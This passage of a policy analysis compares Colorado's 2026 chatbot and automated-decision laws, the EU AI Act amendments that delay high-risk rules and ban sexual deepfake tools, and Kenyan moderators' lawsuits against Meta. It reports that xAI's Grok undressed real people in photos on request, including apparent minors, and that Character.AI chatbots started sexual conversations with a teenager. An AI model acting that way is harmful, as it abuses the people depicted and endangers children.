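- take "technically feasible" measures against sexually explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence;
- give the child or a parent tools to manage privacy and account settings.

This goes further than California's Senate Bill 243, which requires neither age estimates nor tools for parents. Yet the chatbot bill faced much more opposition than the bill that weakened protection for job applicants.

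| Vote | Chatbots (House Bill 26-1263) | Automated decisions (Senate Bill 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| House | 40–24, then 42–22 on the Senate's version | 57–6 |
| Senate | 24–11 | 34–1, then 34–1 on the House's version |

These votes are a poor measure of sympathy for children, because many of the bill's opponents thought it was too weak. The best known was Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died by suicide in November 2023 after using Character.AI. In NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), Montoya says chatbots on the app started sexual conversations that Juliana tried to stop. The family was among those that settled with Character.AI in January 2026.

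Montoya asked Polis to veto the bill, according to *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*, a syndicated story in the Miami Herald. She argued that the phrase "technically feasible" gave tech companies too much deference. The Colorado General Assembly's records don't mention this request, but they confirm that she opposed the bill. Its *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026) lists her among the witnesses against the bill at the House hearing on 26 March, and she testified against it again in the Senate on 5 May. After Polis signed it, she told CBS News that it protected AI companies instead of children.

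Organisations that speak for children and families were on both sides. In the Colorado General Assembly's record of the Senate hearing, the opponents besides her include Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had helped bring the Garcia suit. The supporters included the health advocacy group Healthier Colorado, the state's parent-teacher association, the Boys & Girls Clubs and a coalition against sexual assault.

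Healthier Colorado (2026) disputed Montoya's reading of "technically feasible". It argued that the phrase appears across Colorado law and means only that the technology can do something, whatever the cost. If courts read the phrase that way, it is stricter than the "commercially reasonable" standard for Ruth's human review, which lets a company consider cost. Healthier Colorado also said that each violation could bring a penalty of $20,000.

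The bill's origins also raised suspicion. One sponsor, Representative Sean Camacho, said he had worked with tech companies to write a bill they could reasonably implement, according to The Colorado Sun's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026). In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* listed the bill among six similar state bills that limited how victims could take legal action. Industry supported the Colorado bill and safety advocates opposed it. Google had publicly backed the versions in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

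Montoya's campaign changed the text. Her state senator, Kyle Mullica, spoke of Juliana's death when he proposed an amendment requiring chatbots to end sexual conversations with minors, even those the chatbot had started. The Miami Herald reports that the amendment passed. In October, Montoya's allies at the advocacy group Blue Rising called for a stronger law in 2027, and Weiser, then the Democratic candidate for governor, appeared with them (Sara Wilson, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, 2026).

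### The argument over the detailed rules

The 2026 law leaves the attorney general to decide important questions, including what a company must tell someone like Ruth. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that Weiser's office published draft rules for both laws in August 2026 and took comments until a hearing on 26 October. The rules on automated decisions are due by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

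Businesses asked for more time and lighter duties. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked that the rules apply no earlier than twelve months after publication. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and that the office had not estimated the rules' cost.

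The October draft treats a final score as personal data that a company must disclose on request, so Ruth could see her 41 even though she couldn't correct it. The Chamber also wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, rather than the score itself, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a system operates. It wants companies to name categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of the particular database or data broker. That would make the mistake harder for Ruth to trace if it had come from a broker and not from her CV.

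Another dispute is over how to prove that software influenced a decision. Under the draft, the attorney general can presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the software's output and the decision agreed with it. The Chamber says that this "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the case independently. This division of the burden seems reasonable because the company, not the applicant, has the evidence.

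Crenshaw also wrote that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the law's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence and not default to the software's output.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed for stronger rules. They called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of its provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Labour and consumer groups had accepted the law in May, but the argument over its strength resumed within months. People like Ruth again had organisations to speak for them, opposed by a federation that represents more than three million businesses.

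### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They are part of California's privacy law and cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that the rules apply only if technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

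Once they apply, the California rules go further than Colorado's law. A business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Colorado's law gives no right to opt out (Wilson Sonsini, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

If Ruth applied for a similar job in California, the rules would probably cover her rejection, because nobody read her application. She could learn how the software had processed her information and what output it had produced. But she might not get the opt-out or the appeal, because employers don't have to offer them when hiring software only assesses ability to do the job, provided that it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Ruth could argue that software that misreads CVs does not work, but she would first have to discover the mistake.

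### What the two Colorado laws reveal about causes

The same legislators passed both laws within days of each other, the same governor signed them, and the same attorney general will enforce them. Party control and the state's general attitude to regulation therefore cannot explain why children gained new protection while decision subjects lost some of theirs. The claim about neglected groups also predicts this difference.

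The comparison cannot isolate the reason because the groups differ in too many ways. The harms are not equally severe. Juliana's phone contained the conversations her mother complained about, while the Colorado Sun's account of the two-year dispute over automated decisions names no one whom software had rejected. The bills also had different starting points, because legislators already had an ambitious law on automated decisions to cut back but had no chatbot law.

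The simplest version of Olson's theory does not fit well, because unions and consumer groups represented decision subjects in negotiating the 2026 law. James Q. Wilson's question of who bears a law's burdens is more useful here. The 2024 law put duties on employers, landlords and lenders across the state, many of which had trade associations, so it had more opponents than the chatbot law, which mainly affects the companies that offer chatbots.

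The timing suggests industry influence. Citing the industry's concerns, the state's leaders promised to change the 2024 law almost as soon as Polis signed it, before they could see how it worked in practice. But Polis already had doubts when he signed it, and he may have agreed with the industry without any pressure.

Another possible cause is federal pressure from President Trump's executive order and the court challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The new law doesn't use the term "algorithmic discrimination", which the order criticised. This pressure may have shaped the final text or made a deal more urgent, but it cannot explain why the effort to weaken the law began in 2024.

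Lobbying alone cannot explain the difference between the two laws either. Tech companies also helped shape the chatbot bill, and Montoya thought they had got what they wanted. Yet children had more protection at the end of the session than at the start.

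## The EU's 2026 amendments: a delay for people judged by AI, a ban for victims of sexual deepfakes

While Colorado was rewriting its law on automated decisions, the European Union was postponing its own. The EU AI Act's main rules on hiring software, credit scoring and similar systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation came into force that delayed these protections for people judged by AI until December 2027. The same regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban gave victims of sexual deepfakes, who are third parties, a protection that the original Act did not include.

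### What the Act promised people judged by AI

The Act protects decision subjects mainly through the list of sensitive uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For work, it includes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, monitors performance or assigns tasks according to people's behaviour. Unlike Colorado's replacement law, it also covers access to self-employment. Essential services include public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. The list omits software that ranks prospective tenants, unless it rates their creditworthiness.

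Before selling a listed system, the provider must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A provider can avoid these duties by concluding that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the duties probably apply to most hiring software.

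Suppose a supermarket chain in Lyon uses software to score job applicants and rejects Inès because of her score. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, the chain would have to tell Inès that it was using a high-risk system on her. It would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign a competent person with authority to oversee the system. An employer that uses such a system on its own staff must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

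The chain would not have to assess how the software might affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives that duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A benefits office, for example, must describe whom its system may harm, how, and what it will do if that happens. It must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, which would let national authorities demand more.

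Inès could also ask the chain what part the software played in her rejection. BEUC, the European consumer federation, writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it "successfully called for" this right. Decision subjects had an existing organisation to act for them, which is the exception Olson's theory allows.

According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right may have little practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar one. An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. But the GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act's version would help Inès even if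 a recruiter had looked at her score before rejecting her.

Inès could also complain to the market authority, but the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* only requires the authority to take her complaint "into account". The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* nevertheless calls complaints from individuals an "essential contribution" to enforcement.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, has opened an online complaint form. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the form mainly covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Inès would probably have to complain to a national authority, since PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that national authorities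 handle complaints about other systems.

### Weaker protection for migrants and people subject to policing

The Act's list includes AI that police use to assess the risk of reoffending and AI that helps officials decide asylum and visa applications. But migrants and suspects get weaker versions of several protections that Inès would get.

Employers generally may not use AI to infer their employees' emotions, but border guards may use a system that judges a traveller's honesty from their words and body language. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives this as an example of a high-risk system, which is legal if it meets the Act's requirements. It also gives the example of a system that ranks visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, using nationality "and similar proxies". That system would be illegal only if it amounted to a broader kind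 of social scoring.

The Commission's guidance excludes some border systems from the high-risk rules, such as AI that forecasts migration using aggregate data from which nobody can identify an individual. A government could use such a forecast to decide where to send patrols. The people those patrols stopped would have no right to an explanation of the forecast, because the system never assessed them individually.

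The rules also allow police and migration authorities more secrecy. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, these authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The police also follow a separate law on informing people, which lets states delay or withhold the information. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a suspect who knew exactly how a system worked might evade it, but an asylum seeker's lawyer can hardly challenge a system without knowing that it exists.

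The Act does restrict the police in some ways. Officers who use facial recognition on recorded footage to look for a particular suspect must usually request authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Normally, two people must also confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers may waive this rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

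According to *Recital 60* in the Act's preamble, governments also should not use AI to get around refugee law or to deny people "safe and effective legal avenues" into the EU. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not create a right that an asylum seeker can enforce.

Schneider and Ingram's theory fits this pattern better than an explanation based on severity of harm. If a faulty system marks an asylum seeker's claim as false, that person may be sent back to danger, which is worse than losing a job at a supermarket. Migrants cannot vote in national elections, and many voters distrust them. Their defenders, including the digital rights groups that asked for a ban on AI lie detectors at borders, mostly lost that argument in 2024.

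### What changed in 2026

Accounts of the amendments give different adoption dates because lawmakers approved them in stages. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published it on 24 July, and it came into force three days later.

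| | Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit** | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material** | No specific ban | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
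| **Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content** | From 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale by August |
| **Staff knowledge of AI** | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, with no guaranteed level |

The postponement covers the duties of both providers and deployers, so the supermarket chain does not yet have to tell Inès about its software. The amendments did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. However, that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes hiring software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The chain could argue that it does not owe Inès an explanation until then.

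The high-risk rules may never protect some people, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. By delaying the start date 16 months, the amendments extend this exemption to products that enter the market in that time. For example, if the chain's software was first sold before the new start date and its design has not changed significantly since, the rules would not cover it when Inès applies for a job in March 2028.

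| First sale of the software in the EU | Original timetable | Amended timetable |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Exempt | Exempt |
| January 2027 | Covered | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Covered | Covered |

The date of the first sale determines whether the software is exempt, even if the chain bought its copy later, because the regulation's preamble extends the exemption to other units of the same type and model. Many companies update their software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, depending on what courts treat as a significant change. Still, the exemption gives a developer a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that might make the software fairer.

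Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nothing about them changes. AI in the EU's large migration and border databases must comply by the end of 2030 if it was in use before August 2027.

People judged by AI also gained a few things. Companies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of systems, under strict conditions, though this permission does not oblige them to look for bias. Equality bodies can obtain a system's documents through the market authority. Since 27 July, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This spreads the cost of a case over many people, as American class actions do for shareholders. But EU law defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so these actions may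 suit a borrower better than a job applicant.

The Commission proposed that providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk should no longer have to register it. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but dropped the short summary of why the system qualifies for the exception. Providers must still state in the registration which condition for the exception they rely on.

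### Missing standards or lobbying

The official reason for the delay is that companies and governments were not ready. Harmonised standards are technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into tests and procedures, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the European Parliament's research service documents delays after that request.

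Without standards, a developer of hiring software would know that it had to check its data for bias, but not which checks would satisfy the authorities. If it guessed wrong, it might have to repeat expensive work. Standards would also help job applicants, because a vague duty is hard to enforce.

But the law could have applied without the standards. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that they are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act does need national authorities to enforce it, and many governments were late in setting them up. Caroli therefore considers the governments' delays even more important than the missing standards. This explanation is uncomfortable because the governments that had failed to prepare were also among the lawmakers who approved postponing the Act.

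The case that lobbying led to the delay rests largely on timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled out a pause the next day, but on 19 November it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the listed uses. The Commission's explanatory memorandum linked the proposal to a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden.

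Companies also had plenty of access to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 146 meetings between the largest technology companies and senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025, with AI the most common subject. The group put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. But a meeting about AI may have concerned something other than the delay, such as the rules for advanced models, and these figures cannot show that the Commission would have kept to the original date if the meetings had not happened.

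Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, attributes the change to pressure from the United States and competition from China. Fattahi puts 2024 AI investment at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States. European leaders who worried about this gap may have wanted lighter rules even without lobbying.

The details of the delay help to separate these explanations. The regulation postpones both the technical duties of providers and the supermarket chain's duty to tell Inès that it uses AI. Missing standards are a good reason to delay the technical duties, but a poor reason to delay telling Inès, which takes a sentence on a web page. A defender could reply that it makes sense for all the duties to start together, because the chain needs instructions from the provider and needs to know whether its system is high-risk. That is a fair argument for convenience, but starting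 everything together makes applicants wait for information that companies could give them now.

The Commission originally proposed that the rules for listed uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but prevent the rules from applying sooner if the standards are ready early.

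Negotiators' main public dispute was over the list of regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that this disagreement caused them to miss an expected deal in late April. The final text moves machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's separate law on machines, as manufacturers had wanted. The rules for machines must still provide a consistent level of protection, but manufacturers got an arrangement designed for their industry, while job applicants got the same delay as other people judged by AI.

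Some delay was probably hard to avoid by late 2025 because standards were missing and governments were unprepared. These problems do not fully explain why lawmakers chose a general postponement over a narrower one, and industry pressure seems a likely reason. The evidence of industry influence is weaker than in Colorado, where the state's leaders cited the industry's concerns in writing.

### A retreat from rights, or a law that was too heavy

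Before the Commission made its proposal, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had condemned the wider package of digital reforms it belonged to as a historic rollback of rights. An article in Verdict, a business technology magazine, warned that the delay "risks privileging market speed over rights" and could lead to uneven enforcement between countries. These critics saw the Act as a bargain in which companies could sell AI across the EU under one set of rules and the people affected got protection in return. The delay lets companies keep selling AI before those protections take effect.

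The opposite complaint is that the amendments did too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its real problems lie in its design. The same standards are supposed to work for hospitals, schools and the police. Some products need assessments under several laws, and few organisations are qualified to do them. Companies that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. The Good Lobby makes a similar point about complexity, under the heading "A delay is not a solution".

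Raposo also disputes that complicated rules protect people better, arguing that uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time" and that authorities may apply unclear rules inconsistently. This resembles Peltzman's argument about drug safety rules, and it is a serious objection to a law that is so demanding for small developers. But it applies less to the simpler duties. Telling applicants about the software, or giving them an explanation on request, is simple compared with assessing a surgical robot, and lawmakers could have kept those duties on schedule while they revised the rest.

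Both sides can accept the regulation's new ban on sexual deepfake tools, which Raposo calls "a good rule" that closes "a real gap".

### The Grok scandal

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include that ban. Weeks later, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, xAI's Grok, would readily edit photographs to undress the people in them. A user could reply to a woman's picture asking Grok to put her in a bikini or make her clothes transparent, and Grok would post the result publicly, often beneath the original.

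The best estimates cover the days around New Year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower method over nine days and estimated that 1.8 million images, or about 41% of the total, were sexualised images of women.

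These are estimates of the number of images, and nobody knows how many people the images show. One photograph can produce dozens of fakes, and some images may have shown invented people. The campaign group also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and it did not check which had been made without consent. Even if the true figure were far smaller, it would mean abuse on a scale that earlier "nudify" apps had rarely made visible.

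Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X first let only paying subscribers generate images in public replies, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

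Members of the European Parliament from several parties wanted the AI Act itself to ban nudifying apps. They were already considering the amendments on the delay, which lawmakers had to finish before August. National governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March, and Parliament added one in its amendments of 26 March (European Parliament, 2026). The final law came about six months after the scandal.

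### What the ban covers

The ban applies to AI systems that make or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or "an identifiable natural person engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies only if the system does this without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second ban covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

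The European Parliament and Council did not make a provider liable for every misuse of its system. It breaks the law by selling or releasing one in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's "intended purpose", as with a nudifying app;
- such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without major technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

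The second situation matters most for general tools like Grok. A provider can comply by training the system to refuse such requests, filtering its output and correcting reported misuse. If a determined user gets around good safeguards once, the provider has not necessarily broken the law.

The ban may miss many of the images that caused the scandal. Its preamble lists genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts as examples of intimate parts, and excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake picture of a classmate in an ordinary bikini would usually be outside the ban, however humiliating. Lawmakers had reason to limit the ban, because a broader one might have covered swimwear shops' virtual fitting rooms.

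The ban also doesn't cover many of the people who make the images. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to make such material, and private users are not deployers. The ban therefore covers a company that sells fake nudes, but probably not a teenager who makes one at home. In such cases, victims depend on criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, but governments have until June 2027 to comply.

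The ban is much stronger against companies than most of the Act. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments also made the AI Office the only enforcer for systems that are part of very large platforms, so it can investigate Grok directly and victims can use its complaint form. Fines the AI Office collects go to the EU budget. Victims who want compensation still have to rely on national privacy or image rights laws, which the ban leaves in place.

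### The American approach

The United States had acted before the Grok scandal, when President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of someone without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so the duty to remove images did not yet apply when Grok's pictures spread in January 2026.

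| | EU ban | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Main targets** | Companies that offer the tools, and professional users | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them |
| **Removal deadline** | None in the ban | 48 hours after a valid request |
| **Enforcer** | AI Office or national authorities | Federal Trade Commission for platforms, prosecutors for individuals |
| **Applies from** | 2 December 2026 | May 2025 for the crime, 19 May 2026 for the removal duty |
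| **Victim's right to sue under it** | None | None |

The EU tries to stop companies from offering the tool, while the American law helps once somebody has published the image. For a schoolgirl whose picture is spreading among her classmates, 48 hours may be too long, but the American law gives her something definite to demand from a platform. The EU ban doesn't, though it may prevent the next image.

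In the United States, an Ohio man who had made fake sexual images of people he knew pleaded guilty in April 2026. The Justice Department called it the first conviction under the law. Before the removal duty began, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, warned large platforms in letters that they could face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These are modest first steps, but both came within about a year of the law's adoption.

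Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that platforms will remove lawful material because checking a removal request takes longer than granting it. The law does not penalise people who make false requests, and it gives the person who posted the material no right to object. Some advocates for victims are also concerned, partly because a regulator could enforce the rule selectively against platforms it dislikes.

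### Why these victims won protection

Olson's theory explains this case poorly. Victims of sexual deepfakes are scattered, and many would rather not identify themselves, yet they won a ban in the EU, and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2.

Named victims helped the American law pass. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nude images of her in 2023, and her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz took up her case and became one of the law's sponsors, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Meta, Snap and TikTok also supported the bill, and had little to lose because most large platforms already prohibited such images.

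The timing of the EU's ban strongly suggests that the Grok scandal prompted it. But a similar case had made headlines across Europe while the original AI Act was still being negotiated. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11. Even so, the final Act only required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, which does little for a girl whose classmates already know that the picture is fake.

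The harm sexual deepfakes did to each victim was no less severe in 2023. By 2026, however, people were creating them publicly and on a huge scale with one famous company's product, and lawmakers had an urgent bill they could add a ban to. Focusing events may therefore need both publicity and a suitable bill to change the law, as the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster also suggests.

The ban also had few respectable opponents. Makers of nudifying apps were in a poor position to lobby the Commission, and most large AI companies already claimed to block such images. Wilson's question about who bears a policy's burdens therefore helps explain why the ban passed while the rules on automated decisions were delayed. Schneider and Ingram's theory also predicts a strict ban.

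The harm to deepfake victims was also visible, both to them and to the public. Inès may never find out that software rejected her, and the duty to tell her is among those lawmakers postponed.

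## Data workers in Kenya, compared with authors

Unlike most job applicants rejected by software, data workers usually know what harmed them. Someone who spent two years sorting videos of killings for Facebook remembers the videos and knows whose platform they came from. But Facebook's owner, Meta, hired another company to do this work in Nairobi, and that company hired the workers. Former moderators have been trying to sue Meta in Kenya since 2022. As of December 2026, no court had decided whether Meta owes them compensation.

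### The work and the contract chain

Data labellers attach descriptions to text, images or video so that a model can learn from them. Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove, and companies can use those decisions to train software to filter posts automatically. People have done both jobs at Sama, a San Francisco-based company with a large office in Nairobi. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa.

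One of Sama's moderators, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, used to teach university science. A few weeks into the job, he saw his friends' faces in the material he reviewed. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan labeller, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI company's contractor. In the evenings he was the person behind an AI sex chatbot, changing personas whenever an algorithm prompted him to. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he eventually felt nothing when he saw someone naked, including his wife.

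Data workers may receive only a small share of what AI companies pay for their work, as a contract between OpenAI and Sama shows. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise them. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that labellers could earn up to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover managers, benefits and other costs. The labellers therefore received at most 16% of what OpenAI paid by TIME's figures, or 30% by Sama's.

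Labellers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70 passages per shift.

The chain of contracts looks like this:

An AI company hires an outsourcing firm under a service contract, and the firm hires workers under employment contracts. Money and instructions pass from the AI company through the firm to the workers, and finished work passes back the same way. A worker's claim under employment law normally reaches the outsourcing firm but not the AI company.

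The client at the far left is not the employer, but it can largely determine what the worker sees, what the firm can afford to pay and how long the job lasts. Some labellers are in an even weaker position because they take tasks from a website that treats them as freelancers, so they may have no employer to sue.

Facebook's moderators earned slightly more than OpenAI's labellers. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated for Sama, says he earned about $2.20 an hour. The Associated Press's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that a larger group earned $414 a month for eight hours a day, or about $2.35 an hour assuming 22 working days a month.

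The most detailed evidence of psychological harm comes from the moderators' court case. In December 2024 their lawyers filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He had assessed 144 former moderators and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 81% of them. All 144 had volunteered and were suing, and nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so the figure cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. Still, so many severe cases would be hard to explain if the work had played no part.

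### Four years of rulings on whether Meta can be sued

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that had not employed him. In February 2023 a labour court judge refused to drop Meta from the case, calling it "inopportune" to do so at that stage, as JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports.

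By then Sama was leaving content moderation. It gave the moderators notice of redundancy on 10 January 2023, according to the court's record (Kenya Law, 2023). Meta moved the work to Majorel, another outsourcing firm. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March, 43 moderators brought a second case (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The group later grew to about 185.

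These moderators won their most important order on 2 June 2023. The judge provisionally found that Meta was their true employer, partly because they worked in Meta's own software. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* called the ruling a major blow to the outsourcing model. The court also temporarily halted the redundancies and ordered medical and psychological care for the moderators. If a final judgment adopts the same reasoning, liability will extend beyond the outsourcing firm.

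The order did not bring the moderators a lasting remedy. Settlement talks collapsed that October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. DW's *Kenya* (2023) explains that in December 2023 the court ruled that Meta was not in contempt for failing to pay them, because it had not deliberately defied the court. A speaker in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press disagreed and accused Sama and Meta of repeatedly violating court orders.

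In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. By then they were asking for $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each, though this is a weak guide to what a court might award. Another 30 former moderators have since sued separately for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, as reported in The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

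The cases moved forward again in April 2026, two months after the court postponed its rulings. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court, which had joined Motaung's case with the larger one, refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The court also summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination about her written statement. The moderators say she wrongly claimed that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing them. Her answers could matter a great deal because the argument that Meta was the real employer depends on how much control Meta had.

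This ruling was also about procedure. The court has not yet decided whether the companies committed forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination or unfair dismissal, or harmed the moderators' mental health. In November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, the Kenyan rights group The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

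### The bill that would make outsourcing firms liable

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and the lawsuits worried it. TIME reported that in December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that the law had changed and nobody would take these companies to court again. The law had not changed, but parliament had published the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, sponsored by Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, a month earlier, less than eight weeks after Meta lost its appeal.

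The bill covers subjects ranging from investment certificates to counterfeit goods. Its purpose, according to the official memorandum in the Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), is to improve the environment for business. Three of its 24 clauses concern data workers. The table summarises these clauses as introduced, based on the text in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024).

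| Clause | Change | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | "Employee" would include people who work in an outsourcing arrangement, remotely or on site | Whoever signed the contract of service, normally the outsourcing firm |
| **11** | The outsourcing firm must provide the necessary tools and answer for any claim about the contract of service. It may not argue that someone else benefited from the work | The outsourcing firm |
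| **12** | Health and safety law would cover remote workers and remote workplaces | The same employer |

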